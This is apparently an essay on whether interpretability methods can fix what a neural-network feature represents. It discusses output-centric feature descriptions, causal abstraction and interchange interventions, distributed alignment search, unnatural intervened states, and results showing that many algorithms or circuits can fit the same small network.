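Donald Davidson's Swampman is a more extreme example. By coincidence, particles collide and form an exact physical copy of Davidson, with no history of evolution or learning. On a historical theory, nothing in Swampman's head has any content in the ordinary sense, even though his friends couldn't tell him from Davidson. Defenders of historical theories reply that biology has other historical categories, such as offspring, and that intuitions about Swampman can't settle what representation is. Critics reply that science should classify things by their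 causal powers, which Davidson and Swampman share. The critics seem to be right when it comes to predicting what *h* will do on a red cube, since the weights already determine it. But we can't tell from the weights whether that response would be a mistake, and a historical theory at least gives an answer.

Sometimes the history gives no reason to prefer either property. Suppose a program creates each training example by choosing type 1 or type 0, drawing a red ball for type 1 or a green cube for type 0, and saving the type as the label. The type causes the colour, the shape and the label. Repainting or reshaping the ball wouldn't change its label, so neither colour nor shape caused the label.

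History also can't separate *equilateral* from *equiangular*, which coincide on every possible input. Neander responded to such examples by suggesting that two properties with exactly the same causal powers may be a single property that we represent in different ways. Commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan maintains that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as fine-grained and determinate as those we take mental representations to have.

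### Features whose inputs and effects differ

Whatever the right theory of content, researchers can measure how often labels based on the inputs that activate a feature differ from labels based on its effects on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared the two kinds of label for 12,160 features in four language models. The usual labels come from the texts that activate a feature. Their two *output-centric* methods instead have a language model describe a list of tokens. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the studied model's internal state into a score for each token, then lists the tokens the direction promotes or suppresses most. The other amplifies the feature and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

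Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model containing it wrote text, and did the same with two randomly chosen features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

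Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, and output-centric descriptions did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15% to 30%. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy, but they cite earlier work with similar findings. One group found that neurons often had no causal influence on the concepts in their published descriptions. Another found that several scores based on inputs correlated negatively with a score based on interventions.

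To see how the descriptions differed, the researchers manually compared those that had passed both tests for 100 features of Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google.

| Relation between the input and output descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that together give a fuller description | 23% |
| The output description is more general | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

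The two descriptions were similar for fewer than half of the features, even though each was accurate by its own test. In one example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a feature was active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made the model write about war. They suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

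The war feature is awkward for a definition that requires inputs and effects to match. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* quotes such a definition from Freiesleben, whose second condition is that manipulating the part must change the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. The war feature seems to meet the first condition for business competition and the second for war, so it may represent neither. The definition has the opposite problem with *h*, which meets both conditions for both red and round on the training data.

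The mismatch between the war feature's inputs and its effects need not be a conflict if the feature has two kinds of content. Millikan argued in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) that some representations both describe how things are and direct what to do. The feature might describe the text as being about competition and direct the model towards words about war.

On the downstream account, a feature that promotes "war" would represent something slightly different, like *the next word is probably "war"*. A language model's output predicts the next token, so promoting "war" succeeds when "war" comes next. An output-centric description leaves this out because it records what a feature does but not when doing so succeeds.

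Effects on the output can still reveal something about a feature's total extension. In some of the sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features were "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activated them. For each of 1,850 dead features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-centric descriptions and token lists to write 1,600 prompts. Of the features in the model's main stream of activations, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% of those in its MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons that add to that stream. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token. With so many prompts per feature, some of the successes may have been luck. But a feature with no known activating inputs has no content on the corpus account, while the researchers could use its effects on the output to search for such inputs.

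Amplifying a feature is a crude way to study how later parts of the network use it, however. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* recounts an example in which researchers at Anthropic set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk". In the paper's own experiments on Llama 3.1, the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the amplification and the context.

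The two readers of *r* show why strength matters. An analyst who set *r* to 2.5, five times its maximum, would switch on both A and B and conclude that they use the feature in the same way. To find the difference, she would have to set *r* to a value between 0.1 and 0.3, which no training picture produces.

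## Causal abstraction as a test of what a feature represents

An analyst who amplifies a feature has to choose a strength, and a bad choice can hide a difference between two readers. An interchange intervention avoids this choice by inserting a value that the network produced on another input. Causal abstraction uses these interventions to compare the network with a much simpler model that a person could write down, with variables such as "red" and "round". The simple model describes the network well if changing a part of the network has the same effects as changing the corresponding variable.

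A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable from other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations and whose mechanisms come from its weights. So is the hypothesis that a network computes an object's colour, sets *h* to 1 if the object is red, and copies *h* to the output. An *intervention* overrides a variable's mechanism and fixes the variable at some value, leaving the other mechanisms unchanged.

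In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define when one causal model is a simplified version of another. Let *L* be the network (the low-level model) and *H* the simple model (the high-level one). An *alignment map* gives each variable *X* of *H* a set of variables in *L*, Π_*X*, and a function π_*X* that converts their values into a value of *X*. The sets can't overlap, and they don't have to include every variable in *L*. Together, the functions π_*X* form a function τ that translates a state of the whole network into a state of *H*. They also determine a function ω that translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*.

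Let Run(*L*_*i*) be the state the network reaches when someone runs it with intervention *i* in place. Then *H* is a *constructive abstraction* of *L* if

τ(Run(*L*_*i*)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω can translate. In words, an analyst can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or she can translate the intervention first and run the model with it. If *H* is a constructive abstraction, she ends up with the same state either way.

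Few trained networks would pass such a strict test, so researchers usually report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA). In an interchange intervention, the network runs on the *base* input, and the *source* input supplies the replacement value. IIA is the share of these interventions after which the network and the causal model give the same output. If the base and source are the same, the intervention changes nothing, and the comparison only checks the network's ordinary output.

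### A network that compares two pairs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the definition with a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. The obvious high-level model has two intermediate variables. *E*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, *E*₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and the output is "yes" if *E*₁ = *E*₂.

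Their network receives four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, each 0 or 1. Its first hidden layer computes

*p*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *p*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *q*₁ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *q*₂ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

If the first pair matches, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is 1. So their sum, *p*, is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and the sum of *q*₁ and *q*₂, which is *q*, does the same for the second pair. With the help of a second hidden layer, the network then outputs

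*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*)),

which is 0.01 if exactly one pair matches and 0 in every other case.

The alignment map pairs *E*₁ with the neurons *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *E*₁ is 1 when their activations are equal. It pairs *E*₂ with *q*₁ and *q*₂ in the same way, and the answer "yes" with *y* = 0. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the causal model. We can run the network on the base input (1,1,0,1) and replace the activations of *p*₁ and *p*₂ with those from the source input (0,1,1,1).

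| Run | *p*₁, *p*₂ | *q*₁, *q*₂ | *y* | Network's answer | *E*₁, *E*₂ | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | 1, 0 | no |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | 0, 1 | no |
| Base, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ from the source | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | yes | 0, 0 | yes |

The answer is "no" on both inputs but "yes" after the interchange, as the model predicts. A network that stored the sixteen answers in a table, like Evans's speaker with a separate entry for every sentence, could match the model on every input but would have no part corresponding to *E*₁. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used code to check every case of a larger version, with three shapes instead of two numbers, and found that the network and the model always agreed. That version has 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to replace one intermediate variable and 81³ = 531,441 ways to replace both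 from separate sources.

### Searching for the parts of a trained network

In that network, each variable had its own neurons by design. Training usually spreads a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables, as with the two neurons that computed *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network to compare pairs found no set of neurons that matched *E*₁ or *E*₂. Rotating the axes of a hidden layer's activation space was enough to reveal both.

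*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, a method that finds such a rotation by gradient descent.

1. The analyst writes down a high-level model, chooses a layer of the network and freezes the network's weights.
2. She starts with an arbitrary rotation *R* of the layer's activations. She reserves the first *k* coordinates of the rotated space for the variable she is looking for.
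3. She runs the network on a base and a source, giving activations *h*_base and *h*_source. She rotates both, replaces the first *k* coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back.
4. The network finishes its run on the base from these new activations.
5. She performs the matching intervention on the high-level model, and its output becomes the label.
6. Gradient descent adjusts *R*, and nothing else, to bring the network's output closer to the label. She repeats steps 3 to 6 with many bases and sources.
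7. Finally, she measures IIA on interventions that played no part in the search.

Step 3 has a compact formula. If *D* is a matrix that keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and *I* is the matrix that changes nothing, the new activations are

*R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*R* *h*_base + *D* *R* *h*_source].

The analyst originally had to find a good value of *k* by trial and error. A later version, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation.

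A variable found by the search can have a perfect score whether or not its representation breaks down into smaller parts. *Finding Alignments* describes perfect alignments for two variables, one for whether two objects are equal and one for whether the meaning of one word implies the meaning of another. In both cases, the network's output changed as the high-level model predicted. The representation of word implication consisted of smaller parts that carried the identities of the two words, but the representation of equality did not break down into parts for the two objects.

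### Causal role and content

Geiger, Harding and Icard use this machinery to say when part of a system represents something. They take three conditions from Harding's earlier work, which closely match those that Millière and Buckner report: the part carries information about a property, the system uses that information in the task, and the part can misrepresent. In their example, *x*₃ and *x*₄ stand for two facial expressions, so *E*₂ has the content *these two faces have the same expression*. *E*₂ meets the first condition because the model computes it from *x*₃ and *x*₄, and the second because the output depends on it. It meets the third because, if both faces are smiling and someone sets *E*₂ to 0, it misrepresents them, and the output may be wrong.

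In the network, the neurons *q*₁ and *q*₂ inherit this content because they play the same causal role as *E*₂. The account therefore depends on both what a part responds to and how it affects the output. A part that computed the right thing but had no effect on the output would not represent sameness, and neither would a part that had the right effect but responded to something else. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the contents of the inputs and outputs for granted, much as the upstream account relies on the agreed meanings of pixels.

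Their treatment of error is less satisfying, as they partly acknowledge. Suppose a network treats one particular mismatched pair as a match and therefore gives a wrong answer. A more complicated high-level model, with that exception built into *E*₂, fits the network perfectly and contains no mistake. To call the response a misrepresentation, we have to prefer the simpler model even though it is less accurate. They suggest two possible reasons to do so. The larger system may treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, or simpler models may generally predict better. This is the same choice as the one between "red, and sometimes wrong" and "red, or a green ball in dim light". Causal abstraction lets us state both options exactly, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer the simpler one.

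They also care about prediction because implementation alone explains little if an analyst may use any alignment map, since almost any network then counts as implementing almost any algorithm. They argue that we want explanations of cognition mainly because we see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, want to know how it will change with further learning, and usually can't list everything its task includes.

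Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and we explain this by saying that she computes *E*₁ and *E*₂. We should expect her to be able to compare pairs of arrows too, provided she can tell "up" from "down". If she can tell them apart but can't compare the pairs, we would conclude that her version of *E*₂ represented sameness only within a limited domain. Distributed alignment search raises the same worry, because it might find a variable that exists only on the inputs used in the search. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore think that an algorithm will be a good guide to a system's behaviour on new inputs only if the system runs it on "vehicles native to how the system works".

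This gives us a reason to care whether *h* represents red or round. If we attribute content to *h* in order to predict how the network will respond to a red cube, we need evidence that favours one answer before we test the network on the cube.

### Why intervening on the feature alone can't decide

Switching *h* on did not provide this evidence, and interchange interventions on *h* can't either. For example, suppose the training pictures show red balls and green cubes in two sizes, and the network should output 1 only for large red balls. One hypothesis is that *h* represents red, and another is that it represents round. Under both hypotheses, the network combines what *h* represents with size.

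The analyst takes a large green cube as the base and a small red ball as the source. The output is 0 for both. She replaces *h* in the base with its value from the source, and the output becomes 1. This shows that *h* carries something separate from size and that later parts of the network combine the two correctly. But both hypotheses predicted this result, the first because the source was red and the second because it was round.

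The same thing happens whenever two properties *A* and *B* satisfy *A*(*x*) = *B*(*x*) for every training input *x*. Take two high-level models in which the output is *g*(*V*, *W*), where *V* is the variable that the analyst aligns with the feature and *W* is everything else the output depends on. Both models compute *W* in the same way and differ only in *V*, which is *A* in the first and *B* in the second.

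When the analyst replaces *V* in a base with its value from a source, the first model predicts *g*(*A*(source), *W*(base)) and the second predicts *g*(*B*(source), *W*(base)). The source is a training input, so *A*(source) = *B*(source), and therefore

*g*(*A*(source), *W*(base)) = *g*(*B*(source), *W*(base)).

If she replaces *W* instead, or nothing, *V* keeps its value from the base, which is also a training input, so the predictions are again equal. Under any alignment, each intervention makes the network produce one output, which matches either both predictions or neither. The two models therefore have the same IIA, whether it is 100% or no better than chance.

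Neither more data of the same kind nor a better search helps, because distributed alignment search takes its labels from the high-level model, and the labels for "red" and "round" are identical. If an analyst runs the search once for "red" and once for "round", with the same starting rotation and the same pairs of inputs, she will get the same directions and can give them either name.

The proof depends on each intervention setting the whole of *V* to a value it takes on some training input. It would not apply if an analyst used a red cube as the source, but she doesn't have one. She could instead give the high-level model separate variables for colour and shape, align each with its own part of the network, and intervene on one at a time.

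### A mixed state made from two training runs

In the upstream test, the analyst intervened separately on a colour part, with state *a*, and a shape part, with state *b*. Each corresponding hypothesis is a high-level model with variables *c* and *s*, and its aligned variable is *f*(*c*, *s*), where *f* is one of the four rules that fit the training data.

The analyst runs the network on a green cube (0,0) but replaces the state of the colour part with its state on a red ball (1,1). The model then has to compute *f*(1,0). No training input has these values, so the equality in the proof no longer applies, and the four rules make different predictions. If the analyst replaces the state of the shape part instead, the model has to compute *f*(0,1).

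She can make eight such interventions, because she can replace either part and has two choices of base and two of source. In four of them, the base and the source are the same kind of object, so nothing changes. The other four produce mixed states, two of each kind. If *h* follows the colour part and the network copies *h* to its output, the four hypotheses score as follows.

| Hypothesis about *h* | Prediction for (1,0) | Prediction for (0,1) | IIA on mixed states | IIA on all eight | IIA when she replaces only *h* |
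|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| round | 0 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| both red and round | 0 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| red or round or both | 1 | 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Averaging over all interventions makes the difference look smaller, since the hypotheses predict the same result for half of them. In a larger experiment with many variables, mixed states might be only a small share, so it would make sense to report them separately. The analyst can also take the colour part from one picture and the shape part from another, and use a third as the base. If the result stays the same across many bases, it probably doesn't depend on the size or background of one picture.

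However, the analyst cannot tell from mixed states which part carries colour. A rival could claim that *a* carries shape, *b* carries colour, and *h* represents round. When the analyst replaces *a*, she predicts that *h* will match the colour of the source, while the rival predicts that it will match the shape of the source. When she replaces *b*, she predicts that *h* will match the colour of the base, while the rival predicts that it will match the shape of the base. Colour and shape agree in every base and source because all of them are training inputs, so the rival is right exactly as often as she is, even on mixed states.

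The mixed states show that *h* depends on *a* and not on *b*. The names given to the parts need separate support, such as the arithmetic that computes each part from the pixels. If the network merges colour and shape at its first step, there are no separate parts to combine.

### Are mixed states too unnatural to count?

The analyst wanted to learn what *h* represents before any input separates red from round. A sceptic could object that she has only moved the distribution shift from the inputs to the network's internal states. On training inputs, *a* and *b* are always both in their red-ball states or both in their green-cube states, and she has put the network into a state it had never been in. She might learn nothing from its response about how it normally works.

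States of this kind are common in interpretability research. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a geometric argument to show why they are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius *r*. Then (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*), measured from the centre, are both natural states. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The only shapes that rule this out are boxes whose sides line up with the axes. In our example, the training states are two opposite corners of a square, and the mixed states are the other two. Grant and colleagues also found that, in real models, three popular methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produced states outside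 the natural distribution.

The best reply to the sceptic is that evidence can distinguish red from round only if it involves a state where one occurs without the other, and by assumption training contains no such state. A real red cube would also be outside the training data. If the colour and shape parts respond to it correctly, the cube would put them into exactly the mixed state that the analyst created. The analyst also gives each part a value it takes in training, so only the combination is new. Setting a feature to five times its maximum activation is a more drastic change, and there may be no input that produces it.

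Some new combinations are also harmless. Suppose the shape part's signal is stronger for large balls than for small ones, but later parts depend only on whether it is positive. Combining the colour signal of a large ball with the shape signal of a small one creates a state that never normally occurs, but the output is the same. Grant and colleagues give a general version of this case, in which two signals vary together and later layers use only the sign of one of them.

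The sceptic has a better case when the new state wakes up something that was silent before. Let *a* = 1 for red things and *b* = 1 for round things, and suppose the network computes

*h* = *b* + max(0, *a* − *b*) − max(0, *b* − *a*).

In training, *a* and *b* are always equal, so the two units that compute the differences output zero and *h* copies the shape part. If *a* is larger than *b*, the first unit adds the difference, and if *b* is larger, the second unit subtracts it. In both cases *h* equals *a*. So *h* follows colour in every mixed state, and the analyst would conclude that it represents red.

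Her conclusion correctly predicts what *h* will do on a red cube. But if she also claims that *h* received its value from the colour part during training, she is wrong, because both units that connect *a* to *h* were silent throughout training. Grant and colleagues similarly conclude that whether an unnatural state does harm depends on the claim that the intervention is supposed to support. An account of the total extension of *h* should include the silent units, but an account of the mechanism that operated in training should leave them out.

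An analyst who cares about the second claim can hold the two units at their training value of 0 and recreate the mixed state. In this network *h* would then follow shape, which shows that the earlier result depended on those units. A network that copies *a* directly to *h* has no such units, so its result would not change.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a procedure much like this on four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to each model, made of units with a threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produced. The units therefore stayed inactive until an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By switching the pathways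 off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

They first tried to detect these cases by measuring how far the altered state was from natural ones. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a success due to a hidden pathway above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Successes that relied on hidden pathways tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones were, perhaps because the pathways let small changes change the decision. Distance from the training states alone is therefore not enough to dismiss or defend a mixed state.

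Their own test keeps each later neuron within the range it covers in natural runs with the same output, and measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. When a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, the test scored between 0.82 and 1.00. It scored much lower, between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models, when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. A version that also checks combinations did better on some models and tasks but remained near chance on others. This weakness matters here because a mixed state is an unusual combination of ordinary values and may well produce others downstream.

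Distributed alignment search was particularly prone to the problem. When Liu and Chen ran it on models whose added pathways pushed neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mostly on those pathways. The share was usually lower for "is" and "are", at most about 7% in GPT-2, the smallest model. So if an analyst used such a search to find her colour and shape parts, a high IIA would be poor evidence that the network normally uses them. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual downstream activity to the search cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

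Liu and Chen built these pathways themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often training creates them. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. One exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that was restricted to avoid the directions most likely to carry the real signal, where 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task showed signs of such dependence. The low figures are only partly reassuring because, in the models with added pathways, the same check caught at least 80% of the cases with neurons out of range but at most 2.6% of those that involved only unusual combinations.

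Grant and colleagues propose a different safeguard, which steers the search towards states that resemble natural ones. For each intervention, they average the natural states in which the high-level variables have the intended values, and penalise distance from that average. In a test on artificial data, this reduced the distance from natural states by about three quarters without lowering IIA, and the resulting alignments transferred better to classes left out of the search. But there are no training states to average for the mixed state with red and not round. The analyst could compute the target only from pictures of red cubes, and she would not need an intervention to interpret those.

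## Why causal abstraction does not pick out a single content

Before an analyst builds a mixed state, she must decide which parts of the network stand for colour and shape, and which of their activations count as "red" or "round". The definition of causal abstraction leaves both decisions largely to her. Some of these choices are harmless, such as whether to write 1 or 0 for "red". But if nothing restricts them, she can align a network with an algorithm that has little to do with how the network works.

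### One gate that computes AND or OR

Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at a high or low voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high stands for 1 and low for 0, but it computes OR if high stands for 0 and low for 1.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high = 1 | If high = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
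| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Both readings fit the voltages and the wiring. Philosophers of computation call this computational indeterminacy. Geiger and colleagues name Oron Shagrir among those who would use an independent account of what a system's states represent to narrow down the readings. Suppose the gate unlocks a vault when two guards turn their keys. If a high voltage stands for a turned key at each input and an unlocked vault at the output, the gate computes AND.

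In an image network, the pixels have agreed meanings, which removes most of the trouble with relabelling. For example, in the network that compares two pairs of objects, an analyst could let *E*₁ be 1 for a mismatch instead of a match, provided she also changed the rule that combines *E*₁ with *E*₂. The same activations would still correspond to the same pairs of objects, so she would only have changed her notation.

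Fixing the meaning of the output helps less in deciding whether *h* represents red or round. In training, an output of 1 was the right answer for every red ball, and every one of those balls was also round. Because the network copies *h* to the output, *h* will turn out to represent red if the analyst stipulates that 1 means "red", and round if she stipulates that it means "round". An account that takes the contents of the outputs for granted gives her no basis for choosing between them.

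A gate with three voltage levels can be read as computing different functions even when its inputs have fixed meanings. Suppose its output is low when both inputs are 0, medium when only one is 1, and high when both are 1. It is an AND gate if medium counts as 0 and an OR gate if medium counts as 1. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible readings of a small trained network that takes two bits as input and contains a neuron of this kind. The neuron is most active on (0,0), less active when only one bit is 1, and least active on (1,1). It counts as active only on (0,0) if the cutoff is 0.321, but on every input except (1,1) if the cutoff is −0.003.

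The parts that read such a neuron can use different cutoffs, as the two readers of the feature *r* did, so they might not determine a single right one.

### Two circuits that translate into each other

An analyst can also divide the same system into different variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two circuits for the task of comparing pairs. The familiar circuit compares *E*₁ with *E*₂. The other has a variable *D*₁ that, like *E*₁, is 1 if the first pair matches, but it has no variable for the second pair. Its *D*₂ takes all four inputs and is 1 if the right answer is "yes". The circuit copies *D*₂ to the output and does not use *D*₁.

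The states of the two circuits nevertheless correspond one to one. To translate from the second circuit to the ordinary one, we set *E*₁ equal to *D*₁, and set *E*₂ to 1 if *D*₁ = *D*₂ and 0 otherwise. To translate back, we set *D*₁ equal to *E*₁, and set *D*₂ to 1 if *E*₁ = *E*₂ and 0 otherwise. We can try an interchange intervention on the second circuit, with (1,1,0,1) as the base and (0,1,1,1) as the source.

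| Run of the second circuit | *D*₁, *D*₂ | Translated into *E*₁, *E*₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| Source | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Base, with *D*₁ from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Base, with the translated *E*₁ from the source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | yes |

Replacing *D*₁ doesn't change the answer, because nothing reads it. Replacing the translated *E*₁ changes the answer to "yes", as the ordinary circuit predicts. But the analyst's translation, not the second circuit, compares *E*₁ with *E*₂ and puts the result into *D*₂.

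Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that the second circuit implements the ordinary one in a minimal sense, since the translation lets an analyst fully control the second circuit in the ordinary circuit's terms. They also acknowledge the intuition that someone who solved the task in the second way would not be using the ordinary algorithm, and they find it hard to say what in the second circuit would have the content *these two shapes are the same*. They suggest thinking of it in terms of the operations that set the translated variable, since it can't simply be a set of activation states. To set *E*₁ to 1, for example, an analyst fixes *D*₁ at 1 and also rewrites the rule for *D*₂ so that it depends only on the second pair.

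The choice of variables can change what we conclude a feature represents. Redividing a system is sometimes reasonable: when two neurons carried *c* + *s* and *c* − *s*, half their sum was a good colour variable. But let *g* = 1 if an object's colour and shape agree, as they do for red balls and green cubes, and 0 otherwise. The pair (*c*, *g*) carries the same information as (*c*, *s*). Suppose *h* copies *s*. If we change the colour and hold *s* fixed, *h* stays the same, so the upstream criterion implies that *h* represents round rather than red. If we change the colour and hold *g* fixed, the shape has to change too, and so does *h*, which means that *h* depends on colour when we describe the system with *c* and *g*.

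The network may well have a part for shape and no part for agreement between colour and shape. But that claim relies on a principle about which parts are real, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't include one.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues tested how many explanations of a trained network meet the field's own standards. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. In one approach, they found a part of the network that computed XOR on its own and then interpreted it. In the other, they chose an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. Neither approach produced a unique explanation.

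| What could vary | What they found in the XOR network |
|---|---|
| The part of the network that computes XOR without the rest | 85 circuits that made no errors |
| The logic gates that the neurons of a circuit compute | 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms they tried had perfect IIA |
| The place of an algorithm in the network | 159 perfect alignments for the two algorithms together |

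They didn't count the choice between 1 and 0 as a difference. By convention, the higher activations of a neuron always stood for 1.

The total of 45,543 circuit readings overstates the problem, however, because many of them differ only on combinations of activations that never occur. For example, in another XOR network, the one with the three-level neuron, a first-layer neuron can be read as computing "not both" and its neighbour as computing "neither". Even with the same cutoff, a neuron in the next layer could then be computing OR from these two neurons or copying the "not both" neuron.

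| Input bits | "Not both" | "Neither" | OR of the two | Copy of "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) or (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The red and round problem also arises inside the network. The two names differ only in the last row, and no input produces that combination. An analyst could produce it by taking the value of "not both" from a run on (1,1) and the value of "neither" from a run on (0,0), and the result would support one name over the other. So some of the 45,543 readings would fail a test with mixed states.

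That can't be the whole explanation, because Méloux and colleagues tested the algorithms with interchange interventions and still found more than one that fitted. In the second XOR network, four of the 56 formulas they considered had valid alignments, so the test excluded 52 formulas but didn't single one out.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates, widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700 and the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, reduced the numbers, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These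 networks are all tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

Unlike in the red and round case, the XOR network's training included all four combinations of its two input bits, so every explanation predicts the same outputs for inputs of that kind. The XOR case is closer to that of *equilateral* and *equiangular*, where the complete extension still leaves the content open. In the red and round case, the explanations of *h* also differ about the red cube.

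### Why any algorithm can fit any network

In all these examples, the choice of alignments was fairly limited. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map may use any invertible function of a layer's activations, however complicated, where distributed alignment search uses only rotations. They proved that any algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

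1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that someone could put them in a list, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would lead to it.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
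5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The second assumption is the most doubtful. A network that merges colour and shape into *m* = *c* + *s* gives the same activations for a red cube and a green ball, so it violates the assumption if the inputs include both. But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy it before training, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail for models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold fairly well in practice.

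The proof constructs the alignment one layer at a time.

1. The analyst reserves one coordinate of the transformed activations for each variable. She chooses the map so that every activation pattern the network can reach gets a different number in every coordinate. This is possible because there are countably many such patterns and uncountably many real numbers.
2. Each number then works like a serial number. Given the number in any one coordinate, she can look up which run of the network it came from, and therefore what value the algorithm's variable should have.
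3. She replaces one coordinate in the base with the corresponding number from the source. The result is a combination of serial numbers that no ordinary run produces, so she is free to decide which activation pattern it stands for.
4. She works out what the algorithm would output after the corresponding intervention. She then assigns the combination to an activation pattern that she hasn't used yet and that makes the network give this output. By the third assumption there is at least one suitable pattern, and Sutter and colleagues show that there are in fact uncountably many, so she never runs out.

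In the fourth step, the analyst runs the algorithm herself and stores the answers in the map. The network only has to produce each output from at least one state.

This weakens the evidence from mixed states. Suppose *h* follows the colour part of a network's input, and the inputs are the training pictures of red balls and green cubes. "Red", "round", "both" and "either" all give the right answer for every picture, so each corresponds to an algorithm that the theorem covers. With a fixed alignment, "red" scored 100% on mixed states and "round" scored 0%, but an analyst who may choose any map can give "round" 100% too. She only has to make the combination of a green cube's colour and a red ball's shape stand for an unused state that leads to an output of 1. The test in the previous section worked because she had fixed the alignment before considering what each hypothesis needed.

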